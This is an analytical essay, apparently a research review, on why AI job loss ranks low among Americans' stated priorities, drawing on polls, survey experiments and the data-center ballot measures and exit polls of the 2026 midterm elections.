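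In Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted later the same month, 69% of 1,800 registered voters agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, and people tend to agree with statements that polls present to them. But even the 34% who agreed strongly are many times the 3% who raised technology themselves.

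Some people who answered "jobs" in AP-NORC's polls may have meant AI. If so, the share naming jobs should have grown as AI improved. That share was 11% in both 2023 and 2024, and the increase to 14% in 2025 is within the margin of error. Among independents, it rose from 14% to 23% in a year, but the margin of error for that group was about nine points. Any real increase could also be due to unemployment, which was relatively high in late 2025, rather than AI.

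### Altman's objection to naming one top issue

Drew Altman, president of the health research organization KFF, thinks people read too much into issue rankings. His *Are Health Care Costs THE Top Issue for Voters?* (2026) compares several polls about household costs. When KFF asked in June how worried voters were about affording various things, health care came first. But when CNN asked people to name their family's biggest economic problem in their own words, food, gas and housing were all well ahead of health care.

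Altman explains this by distinguishing worries from problems. Only about one in ten people go to the hospital each year, but many more fear a large bill because they can't predict it. People pay for food and gas all the time and know roughly what to expect, so they readily name those costs as problems.

The same reasoning could apply to losing a job to AI. This is rare so far, but it would be expensive and hard to predict, so people can easily worry about it yet are unlikely to name it when asked about today's problems.

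Altman concludes that the search for a single top issue is "artificial", because families pay all these costs from one budget. A worker who fears both a rent increase and a layoff may have one worry, running out of money. Asking that worker to choose between "cost of living" and "AI" splits the worry in two, and the worker will probably choose "cost of living" because they can see the rent increase coming.

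This is a strong argument against making much of the difference between first and second place, but it does less to explain why an issue ranks near the bottom. Altman says health costs are a top concern however pollsters ask, whereas AI does well when people can choose several issues and badly whenever they have to rank them. If voters simply treated AI as part of the cost of living, more of them should pick it as a second choice, but only 2% did in Puck's July poll.

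### Blaming trade and immigrants

A more radical version of this view holds that people suffer from automation but complain about something else. They misattribute job losses to a cause other than the main one, for example by blaming trade when automation eliminated more jobs. Someone coding the survey responses could then record every answer correctly and still miss the role of technology.

Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame?*, examined a large American survey from the 2016 election. Of 3,650 answers to an open question about the country's most important problem, only three mentioned automation or technology. Yet Wu cites an estimate that higher productivity from new technology caused over 85% of manufacturing job losses between 2000 and 2010, while trade caused 13%. That estimate attributes rising output per worker to technology, which may exaggerate technology's share, and Wu notes other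 research showing that Chinese imports did lead to job losses.

To test for misattribution, Wu matched 2,652 people to detailed occupations based on their descriptions of their work. Each occupation had a score from 0 to 1 for how easily computers might take it over, taken from the Frey and Osborne study that put 47% of American jobs at high risk. Wu then compared the scores with people's views on immigration, trade and companies that move work abroad, adjusting for education, income, party, nationalism, ethnic prejudice and several other factors, including how much each industry competed with imports.

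Workers at greater risk of automation were more hostile to immigration and trade. Compared with workers at the lowest possible risk score, those at the highest had about 1.6 times the odds of wanting tighter limits on immigration and about 1.4 times the odds of being more opposed to free trade agreements. Wu found no clear link between automation risk and views on moving work abroad, perhaps because 70% of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

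These workers might have had good reason to fear foreign competition, so Wu repeated the analysis with people whose work faces little of it, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. The links with immigration and trade were about as strong for this group. A restaurant server has little to gain from a tariff on steel, which makes misattribution more plausible.

The study still doesn't show whom people blamed, because Wu inferred blame from their views on policy and didn't ask what they thought caused job losses. The risk scores are also forecasts, so workers with high scores hadn't necessarily lost anything to machines. Among people still in the labor force, those in occupations that had already been heavily automated were, if anything, less opposed to trade. Wu suggests that they had survived automation and benefited from it. But people who were out of work were more hostile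 to both trade and immigration if their old occupation was highly automated.

Party politics is a rival explanation. In the 2021 book *Winners and Losers*, the political scientist Diana Mutz pointed out how quickly opinion on trade split along party lines. Democrats and Republicans had similarly positive views of free trade agreements in 2014, but by 2017–18 more than two thirds of Democrats and barely one third of Republicans viewed them positively. Automation can't have changed enough in three or four years to explain this split, and it affected supporters of both parties. Wu's adjustment for party deals with part of the problem, but a worker can accept a candidate's message about trade without changing party.

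Politicians also have reasons to blame job loss on foreigners rather than automation. Wu points out that a tariff or a border wall sounds like a simple remedy, whereas few voters want to give up cash machines to save bank tellers' jobs. In 2016, Hillary Clinton was the only major presidential candidate to acknowledge the challenge of automation, and her campaign website mentioned it just six times. The pattern may extend beyond the United States. Wu cites a study that linked the threat of automation to support for radical right parties in 11 West European countries.

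If people still misplace blame this way, some of the 10% of Americans who named immigration in September 2026 could be reacting to harm from AI. But a person who blames immigrants for a lost job is worried about immigrants and would probably choose immigration even from a list that included AI, so it would be misleading to count that answer as hidden worry about AI.

Americans are also much more willing to blame machines for job losses than they were in 2016. Most expect AI to cut jobs, and many believe they know someone who has already lost work to it. Some of them are probably blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes, so these mistakes could now overstate AI's role as easily as understate it.

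### Which categories could hold hidden worry?

Gallup's jobs category can't include much worry about AI, because only 1% of Americans gave an answer in that category in September 2026. The question can pick up fear about jobs when it is widespread. The share of Americans who named unemployment or jobs rose from 29% in August 2011 to 39% in September, when unemployment was still around 9%, according to Gallup's *Unemployment Re-Emerges as Most Important Problem in U.S.* (2011).

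However, Gallup's question may miss a milder rise in concern. In a Pew Research Center survey in April 2026, 36% of adults called unemployment a very big problem, up 11 points from early 2025. Only 2% named it to Gallup that month. But unemployment still tied for last among the 13 problems on Pew's list, so it ranked low even when people could rate each problem separately.

The largest economic category that could hide AI is "economy in general", with 11% in September. Inequality, wages and lack of money add up to another 4%. As a rough and fairly generous guess, suppose that AI was behind all the technology answers, half of the jobs answers, a quarter of those about inequality, wages and money, and a tenth of those about the economy:

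1 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.1 × 11) = 3.6%

That would be more than three times the share Gallup counts under technology, but slightly below the 4% who named fuel prices. To reach the 13% who named the cost of living, AI would also have to be the reason for nearly all the general answers about the economy.

The government category is bigger, at 30%, and some of the people in it may be angry that politicians are doing nothing about AI. They could also be angry about almost anything else, and Gallup's figures don't show why. Pollsters who keep the original answers could search every category for mentions of AI, machines or automation. For answers as short as "the economy" or "the government", an interviewer would need to ask what about it worries the person most.

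Answers to list questions suggest that wording and coding are probably not hiding a large group of Americans who already put AI first. When people choose from a list, nobody has to interpret their answers, and very few pick AI even when it is an option. Adding AI to the lists also drew hardly any voters away from jobs. Wording and coding can still make the small share who name AI look even smaller, and a question about the future might raise that share considerably.

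## Whether a nearer or more concrete threat changes priorities

Researchers can test some of the explanations for AI's low rank by telling people that job losses are close, showing them what AI can do, or giving them a story about workers who lost their jobs to AI. The explanations predict different effects on AI's rank.

| Explanation for the low rank | Told that job losses are near | Shown what AI can do | Given a concrete story |
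|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent problems take up attention | Little change while prices and war dominate | Little change | A brief rise, until other news returns |
| The threat feels distant or seems to fall on others | A rise | A rise if AI does the person's own work | A rise if the worker resembles the reader |
| News coverage and parties set the ranking | Little change from one message | Little change | A rise if coverage continues or a party takes up the story |
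| Friends and coworkers shape the ranking | Little change | A rise if people then talk about it | A rise if the story is about someone they know |
| People are waiting for visible losses | Little change, because a forecast is not a loss | Little change | A rise if the losses are clearly widespread |
| Wording and coding hide the concern | Little change if the question is about today | Little change | More answers about "jobs" than about AI |

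Only the distance explanation clearly predicts that a nearer date will raise AI's rank, so finding no change in these experiments would weaken it the most. Nearly all the other explanations are consistent with that result, so it wouldn't show which of them is right.

The main experiments measured worry, support for policies or reactions to messages, not how people rank AI against other issues. Worry is probably easier to change than rank, so a message that doesn't raise worry is unlikely to raise AI's rank. Even a message that does raise worry might not change how people rank AI.

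### Telling people that the date is near

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran the most direct test of whether a nearer date matters. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI would become able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth, a control group, saw no timeline, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

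Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies, including limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about job loss, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025). They also did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a timeline were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy views were no different.

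Only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, which is the opposite of what the distance explanation predicts. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more credible than a claim that AI was about to replace them. Someone who read the 2026 forecast in March 2024 could see that their office had barely changed and reasonably doubt that it would be transformed within three years.

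The credibility explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, as UC Merced acknowledges. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 text raised worry about losing a job within the next decade, although someone who took the date literally should have felt safer until the 2050s. Perhaps the texts mainly reminded people that AI threatens jobs, and the date made little difference.

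Chance could also explain why only one version had a significant effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the difference between any two on a yes-or-no question would have to be nearly 6 points to be statistically significant. As an invented example, suppose the 2026, 2030 and 2060 texts raised the share of worried people by 4, 4 and 6 points. Only the 2060 result would be significant, even though the three texts might have had the same effect. With the three groups combined, the average increase of 4.7 points would just be significant, which is the pattern Menon and Zhang found. The 2060 result is therefore weak evidence that distant dates frighten people more.

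The lack of any change in policy support is harder to dismiss, because it held even when the three groups were combined. It also fits an older American experiment that varied the time frame in a question about automation and jobs. GovAI's *Trend across time* reports no significant differences between the time frames. If anything, people were slightly more optimistic about later periods, possibly because they expected institutions to adapt eventually.

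Menon and Zhang's participants judged the forecasts against the AI models of early 2024. People who have used the far more capable models of 2025 and 2026 might find a near date easier to believe. But many Americans now expect job losses fairly soon without a researcher telling them. Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) found that 68% of 1,000 respondents in May 2026 agreed that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years, while 11% disagreed.

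Expecting widespread job losses within a decade is evidently not enough to make most people put AI at the top of their priorities. A decade may still seem too far off, and an experiment that gave participants a credible warning of losses next year could have a larger effect.

### Letting people use AI

Using AI gives people more direct evidence than a forecast does. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) expected that using it would frighten people. In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts. They randomly assigned 504 of them to use ChatGPT on three tasks and told the other 537 to do the tasks without it. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated document. The best performers in each group earned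 a bonus.

Using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI and did not make them more afraid of losing their job to technology in the next five years. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think AI benefits people like them or has more benefits than drawbacks, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or want the government to limit it.

At the same time, they became more supportive of government training programs. Support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs also rose, but those effects were only borderline significant. Haslberger and colleagues think that people who used AI felt safe themselves but worried about workers who might not be. This would explain both results, but the team hadn't registered it as a prediction before the experiment.

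The survey ended with an open question about what mattered most in addressing AI's effects on the labor market. The team excluded 38 answers that AI had probably written, 37 of them from the group that had been using ChatGPT. In the remaining answers, people who had used ChatGPT devoted a slightly smaller share of their answers to job losses and government help, and a slightly larger share to the technology's limitations, than people who had not. Each difference was less than 1.5 percentage points.

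Several features of the experiment could have kept fear low. The median participant finished the survey in about 28 minutes, and the tasks were general office work rather than the core of anyone's own occupation. Everyone already had an account, though 23% never used it. The AI models of 2023 were much weaker than today's. Someone who found ChatGPT useful for editing an email might react differently to watching a current model do a week of their work.

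The results also differed by education. Among people without a university degree, the share who feared losing their job to someone better with technology rose from 6% to 14% when they used ChatGPT. Among graduates it fell from 11% to 8%, but that change was not statistically significant. This suggests that half an hour with AI can reassure some workers and worry others, though the researchers compared many groups on many questions, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

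Surveys of workers who use AI seem to contradict one another. Hartley and colleagues found more fear among those who used it for more hours. But *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, an analysis by the American policy research group EIG, found that workers who don't use AI are 31 points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs.

The two findings are compatible because Hartley and colleagues asked about the respondent's own job, while EIG asked about jobs in general. Jacobs found both patterns among active AI users in India and, less strongly, in Denmark. Even in India the differences were small, at 0.28 standard deviations for people's own jobs and 0.17 for society. None of the three surveys can show that using AI caused the differences.

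If using AI makes workers more afraid for their own jobs but calmer about everyone else's, wider use might not raise AI's rank among the public's priorities much. Those workers might be no more likely than before to call AI the country's main problem.

### Watching AI do one's own job

Showing people AI doing tasks from their own job may have more effect. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of AI performing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The videos affected workers' support for restrictive measures such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

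This result supports the distance explanation more than the UK experiment does, because videos that brought the threat close to each person had some effect. It might also explain why so many other studies found no effect on policy preferences. Researchers often ask about unemployment benefits or a basic income, but people who feel threatened by a technology may prefer to slow it down. Haslberger and colleagues cite a Spanish experiment in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers.

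Imagining more capable AI can also make people more willing to hand work over to it. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* describes a survey led by James Riley of Harvard Business School. When people imagined future AI that outperformed humans at a lower cost, they supported automating 58% of occupations, nearly double the share they had supported otherwise. Much of the resistance to automation therefore seems to come from doubt that AI can do the job well. People still had moral objections to automating a significant number of occupations, but for the rest, a convincing demonstration of AI could make them more accepting of automation instead of more afraid of it.

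### Stories and facts about automation

The results for AI resemble what researchers found before ChatGPT existed. In three experiments reported in the 2019 paper "No Rage Against the Machines", Zhang told Americans about the risk of automation. Participants learned that automation threatened jobs more than immigration or trade did, but they didn't change their views on immigration or trade, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). The information also didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers, as Zhang wrote in Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019).

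Haslberger and colleagues found that the information changed participants' factual beliefs about automation, whether it described a general risk or the risk to their own job. Participants accepted that machines were a larger threat than they had thought, but they still wanted the same things from the government.

Zhang's experiments gave people facts about risk, but *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) used a more concrete story. In August and September 2022, 2,977 American adults read a short, newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its workforce. One version gave no reason for the layoffs. In the others, the company was replacing the workers, many of whom would probably become unemployed or have to take lower-paid jobs, with machines.

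Learning that machines were responsible for job losses did not increase people's support for government help. It made them more worried about American jobs in general, but not about their own occupation. They were also more likely to think the company was justified, and did not see automation as particularly unfair to workers.

Ladreit's study isolates the effect of blaming machines for layoffs. Everyone in it read about layoffs, so it cannot show what effect a concrete story has by itself. Close to three quarters of those who read the version with no stated cause already supported retraining and financial help, so support had limited room to rise. Still, blaming machines made readers more worried about the country's jobs, and Gallup's question should detect that kind of worry if it grows strong enough.

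One result differs from Zhang's. When the article gave no cause, people who said they had lost work to robots or foreign competition supported tariffs and limits on immigration more than others did. The difference disappeared when the article named machines as the cause. So a concrete story might correct some people's mistaken beliefs about who took the jobs, even if a table of risks doesn't. But that wouldn't necessarily make automation a priority for them.

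The cause of the layoffs seems to matter more than how vivid the story is. Ladreit describes an experiment by Di Tella and Rodrik in which people read similar stories about job losses at a manufacturing company. They wanted much more protection from imports when trade was the cause, but demand for protection or financial help rose relatively little when the cause was automation. Battiston and colleagues cite a similar finding that promises to protect workers helped political candidates less when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring. People can be angry at a foreign competitor or a company that moves abroad, but they may see a machine that makes food more cheaply as ordinary progress.

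More information can even reduce concern. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany research findings on automation's likely effects on the labor market. A majority had seen digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, and the findings made people less worried. Whether support for policies rose or fell depended on what people had believed beforehand. A campaign that told the public what researchers expected might therefore calm as many people as it alarmed, at least when most of the evidence pointed to modest losses.

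### A politician's warning

Battiston and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, in October and early November 2024. Some participants read nothing about AI's economic effects. The others read a fictitious politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. Participants then answered questions about policy and could sign a petition on Change.org.

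Even without a statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of the petitions. The pessimistic statement increased the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points. It also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they wrote down their reasons for or against intervention. A short warning can therefore bring AI job loss to mind for at least a few minutes.

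It did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition. None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later, the effects on their policy views had disappeared. An American presidential election and the collapse of the German government between the two surveys may have made the statements easier to forget.

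According to the paper's subtitle, politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential", but only the optimistic and balanced statements did so, reducing willingness to sign by about 3 points. A party's warning about job losses would be more like the pessimistic statement, which had no clear effect. That statement may have moved some people over 65, among whom the share choosing the pessimistic petition rose by 7.7 points, though this was only one of many groups the researchers examined. The result is also surprising because most people over 65 have no job to lose.

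Signing a petition is closer to making AI a priority than agreeing that politicians should intervene, because it takes some effort. Almost 43% of all participants said they intended to sign, but only about 3% signed on the website. The survey company had insisted on putting the link at the end, so some people probably closed the page without following it. Even so, a campaign that counted stated intentions would greatly overestimate its support.

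These results fit the view that attention to AI fades when other news arrives. They also fit the view that news coverage and parties have to repeat a message before it lasts, since participants read only one statement, by a fictional politician. They give less support to the distance explanation. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action without making people feel more at risk themselves, so personal distance apparently hadn't been keeping that demand low.

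### Which warnings people find most compelling

The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, has tested which warnings people find most compelling. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant picked the most and least compelling of four random messages, and did this 15 times, in a maxdiff test like the one Blue Rose Research ran on issues.

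On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about human extinction did worst. Extinction ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. The researchers conclude that people respond to risks they can connect with their own lives rather than to distant, abstract ones.

The result fits the distance explanation, but people may also find extinction less likely than job loss, or too unpleasant to think about. A message that finishes last can still have an effect, and Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines did raise concern about catastrophe. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of a single message could change the theme's result. One mental health message told a concrete, personal story about an AI therapist, yet it did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme.

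A more basic limitation is that participants compared messages about AI only with other messages about AI. They had to choose one each time, even if they cared about none of them. Participants could choose jobs over extinction by a wide margin and still all rank AI below groceries, rent and the war. Blue Rose Research's message tests have a similar limitation, because they measured support for Democrats rather than how important people considered AI.

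Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want to mobilize the public. That gives them a reason to find out which messages work, so their ranking of themes is probably honest. It also calls for care with their larger claim that campaigns about jobs and children can make AI a more salient issue. They didn't examine this claim in their message test, and instead support it with the history of other movements, such as those for civil rights and gun rights.

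Focus group research suggests that making the threat more concrete may not easily change the public's priorities. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A worker who responds to a frightening message by signing up for a course has taken the threat seriously, but may have no reason to name it when a pollster asks about the country's problems.

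The foundation's earlier survey, in June 2025, found the same gap between concern and priority as the American polls. It covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Across the five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, but people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

### Measuring rank directly

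A better test would give a warning about AI and jobs to some people, chosen at random, and then ask everyone to name the country's most important problem. It would need a large sample, because so few people name AI to begin with. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share who name AI, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would take roughly 770 per group, more than Menon and Zhang had. A test that asked people to choose between pairs of issues would need fewer participants, because it would also detect AI rising from twentieth place to tenth.

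The warning should probably also be longer than one paragraph. Experiments with altered television news in the early 1980s found that several days of stories about pollution or defense raised those problems in viewers' rankings. A single text read in under a minute would probably have less effect. A second interview a month or two later would show whether any rise had lasted despite other news.

More recently registered experiments still focus on beliefs and policies. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), which ran in June, randomly assigned people to one of three video conditions. Its main outcomes include expectations about the labor market, support for redistribution and AI regulation, and whether people sign up to improve their skills. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* compares six kinds of information and emphasizes people in low- and middle-income countries,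 whom most earlier studies left out. It measures beliefs, willingness to adopt AI, and policy views.

Okubo and Wagner (2026), in *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, are telling participants in a long-running Japanese survey how many people's work is exposed to AI. They have the participants' answers from earlier years and plan to survey them again in early 2027 without repeating the information. This could show whether a fact about AI and work stays with people for several months, though the planned questions cover beliefs and policies, not which problem people consider most important.

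## What the November 2026 US elections showed

Participants in these experiments read about AI taking jobs or watched it happen on a screen. The midterm elections of November 3, 2026, allow a rougher comparison with a more visible effect of AI. Voters in dozens of American towns decided whether to allow data centers, the warehouse-like buildings full of computers that run AI models. A town can't vote against the loss of a job that an employer quietly stops advertising because, unlike a proposed data center, that loss has no address, developer or date for a council vote.

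Voters rejected data centers by huge margins where they could vote on them, but when pollsters asked what mattered most nationally, only a few percent chose data centers. Data centers are easier to picture than AI job loss, so this suggests that job loss does not rank low mainly because it is hard to picture.

### The local ballot measures

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, counted 41 local measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or supported construction (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

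Ohio had 21 measures, more than any other state. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Conneaut and Defiance banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Urbana banned them outright. Wilmington's city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by then.

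The Wilmington case comes from Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), which tracked 47 measures and found that the restricting side won 46. Totals differ partly because people disagree about which measures to count. Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes requirements for voter approval if their purpose was to stop a data center. Ballotpedia's list included a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The day after the election, the libertarian magazine Reason counted two losses.

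Lundry also compared the results by type of measure.

| What voters decided | Measures | Average vote for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question on whether they want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rule about procedure that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
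| Conditions on data centers that seek a tax break | 1 | 87% |

The only measure to fail was a procedural rule in Harwood, North Dakota. It would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects, and about 75% of 430 voters rejected it. Lundry concludes that people say no to a data center they can picture but are divided about a process. That is plausible, but five measures in five places are weak evidence. Some Harwood voters may have opposed the rule because they wanted a different kind of factory.

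The measures also don't represent the country. They drew roughly 260,000 votes, while more than 100 million Americans voted in each of the previous two midterms. Towns tend to hold such votes when a developer has shown interest or opponents have organized, so we expect stronger feelings there than elsewhere.

### How quickly opinion turned

National polls show the same pattern, however, and opinion changed quickly. In September 2025, 44% of Americans supported building data centers and 42% opposed it, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By March 2026, 71% opposed building one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant.

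Opposition to local data centers kept growing through the summer, from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Those figures are lower than Gallup's at least partly because Annenberg's respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed construction, and 25% did so in the summer. In Quinnipiac polls, opposition rose from 65% in March to 72% in September. More than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers by August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

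Americans evidently can change their minds about one part of AI within months, since this shift happened while opinion about AI in general barely moved. In both Annenberg surveys, about 4 in 10 adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and about two thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

### What the exit polls found

In exit polls reported by NBC News and CBS News, 76% of voters opposed having a data center in their own community. The two networks' figures may come from the same interviews, since American networks often share an exit poll. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports opposition from 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans, and from large majorities of voters in every closely fought Senate race.

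Pollsters also asked people how much the subject had affected their vote for Congress. In the NBC exit poll, 23% called it a "crucial" factor and 33% a "major" one, or 56% in total. In the AP Voter Poll, about 1 in 4 called AI data centers "crucial". About the same share therefore chose the strongest answer in both polls, although Lundry presents the results as very different.

Lundry describes the subject of NBC's question as "AI and data centers", while Reason describes it as "AI data centers". Someone who feared losing a job to AI and didn't care about data centers could have answered "crucial" to the first version but not to the second.

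Other polls from the same weeks produced figures anywhere from 57% down to 1%.

| What people had to answer | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote (TrueDot.ai, first half of sample) | 57% "a lot" or "some" | Lundry |
| How big a factor AI and data centers were in their vote for Congress (NBC exit poll) | 56% crucial or major | Lundry |
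| Whether candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote at all (TrueDot.ai, second half of sample) | 33% influenced | Lundry |
| How important data center construction was to their vote for Congress (Gallup, October 1–19) | 30% "extremely important" | EconoTimes |
| The most important issue facing the country (NBC poll, October) | 3% AI data centers | Reason |
| The most important issue in their vote (TrueDot.ai) | 3% data centers, 14th of 15 issues | Lundry |
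| What drove their vote (Cygnal, after the election) | 1% AI, the lowest of the options | Mills |

The TrueDot.ai poll of 1,952 registered voters included an experiment that explains part of the range. The pollsters asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. They asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked how much only if they said yes. The share who reported an influence was 24 points lower in the second group. Many people will say an issue influenced them when the question implies that it did, so NBC's 56% probably overstates the real influence.

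OpenAI paid for the TrueDot.ai poll and has an interest in data centers looking unimportant. But NBC's October poll also found 3% with a similar question, so OpenAI's sponsorship is unlikely to explain the low figure.

In Gallup's survey, 30% of voters rated data centers "extremely important", a rating they could give to any number of issues. 47% gave it to the situation in Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as the leading issues. Data centers were therefore well behind the leading issues, but 30% is a lot for a subject that had hardly featured in national politics two years earlier.

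### How all of these can be true

People take a position on one question when they vote on a ballot measure, but they have to weigh that question against everything else when they vote for Congress. In the invented example below, two voters give each issue a weight from 0 to 10, which goes to the candidate whose position on that issue they prefer (R for the Republican, D for the Democrat).

| | Cost of living | Immigration | Iran war | Data centers | Republican's total | Democrat's total |
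|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 9 (R) | 7 (R) | 8 (D) | 5 (D) | 16 | 13 |
| Voter B | 9 (R) | 3 (R) | 8 (D) | 5 (D) | 12 | 13 |

Both voters would support a local ban on data centers and name the cost of living as their top issue. Voter A still chooses the Republican, as many of the 62% of Republicans who oppose a local data center presumably did. Voter B chooses the Democrat, but would have chosen the Republican by 12 to 8 if data centers had not been an issue.

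Cygnal's 1% would not include either of these voters, even though data centers changed one's vote, so it is not an upper limit on how many votes the issue changed. NBC's 56% could include both, so it isn't a count of changed votes either.

Small effects can also decide a close race. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". If 1 voter in 40 had switched from Brown to Husted, the race would have been a tie. None of these questions can reliably detect an influence on so few people.

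The figures count against one version of the distance explanation. Data centers are about as concrete as an effect of AI can be, and three quarters of voters opposed having one nearby, but the issue still ranked 14th of 15 when people had to name just one. Making AI job loss equally visible might therefore produce large majorities on direct questions about it without bringing it close to the cost of living in the rankings.

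### The argument over whether AI decided votes

Chow (2026) argues in the Time article *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped shape important races as Democrats won control of Congress. "It Was a Data Center Election After All", in Reason, goes further. It cites the ballot measures and the exit polls, and points out that the 3% who named data centers is still far more than the share who would have done so in 2024. It also argues that voters worry about data centers mainly because of electricity prices, so the issue added to their anger about the cost of living.

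Some pollsters and campaign groups support this view. Survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, writing in Talking Points Memo, suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt them. An exit poll commissioned by the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms.

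CBS News adds that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but this is weak evidence that the issue changed votes, because Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers (87% to 62%). If the two parties had equal numbers of voters, Democrats would make up 58% of the partisans who opposed data centers (87 ÷ 149), even if the issue had changed no votes. The same problem affects the Ohio exit poll, in which opponents of a local data center voted for Brown (CBS News, 2026).

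In Newsweek, Mills instead emphasizes signs that AI had little effect on the vote. Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said at a webinar a week after the election that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes. Lundry takes a middle position, calling it "an affordability election" in which data centers were the part that voters could see. In NBC's exit poll, about 9 in 10 voters called government corruption and the cost of living crucial or major factors, and about three quarters said the same of the Iran war and immigration enforcement.

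Democrats also had plenty of other reasons to win. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists high prices, the war and its effect on gas prices, and the usual midterm gains for the party out of power. Garofalo works for an advocacy group and sympathizes with the revolt, which makes the concession more credible.

Individual candidates' results don't settle the argument. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, and suggests that Republicans had weakened the attack by turning against data centers too. That could be right, but struggling candidates may also be quicker to try a new message. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers before the election, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

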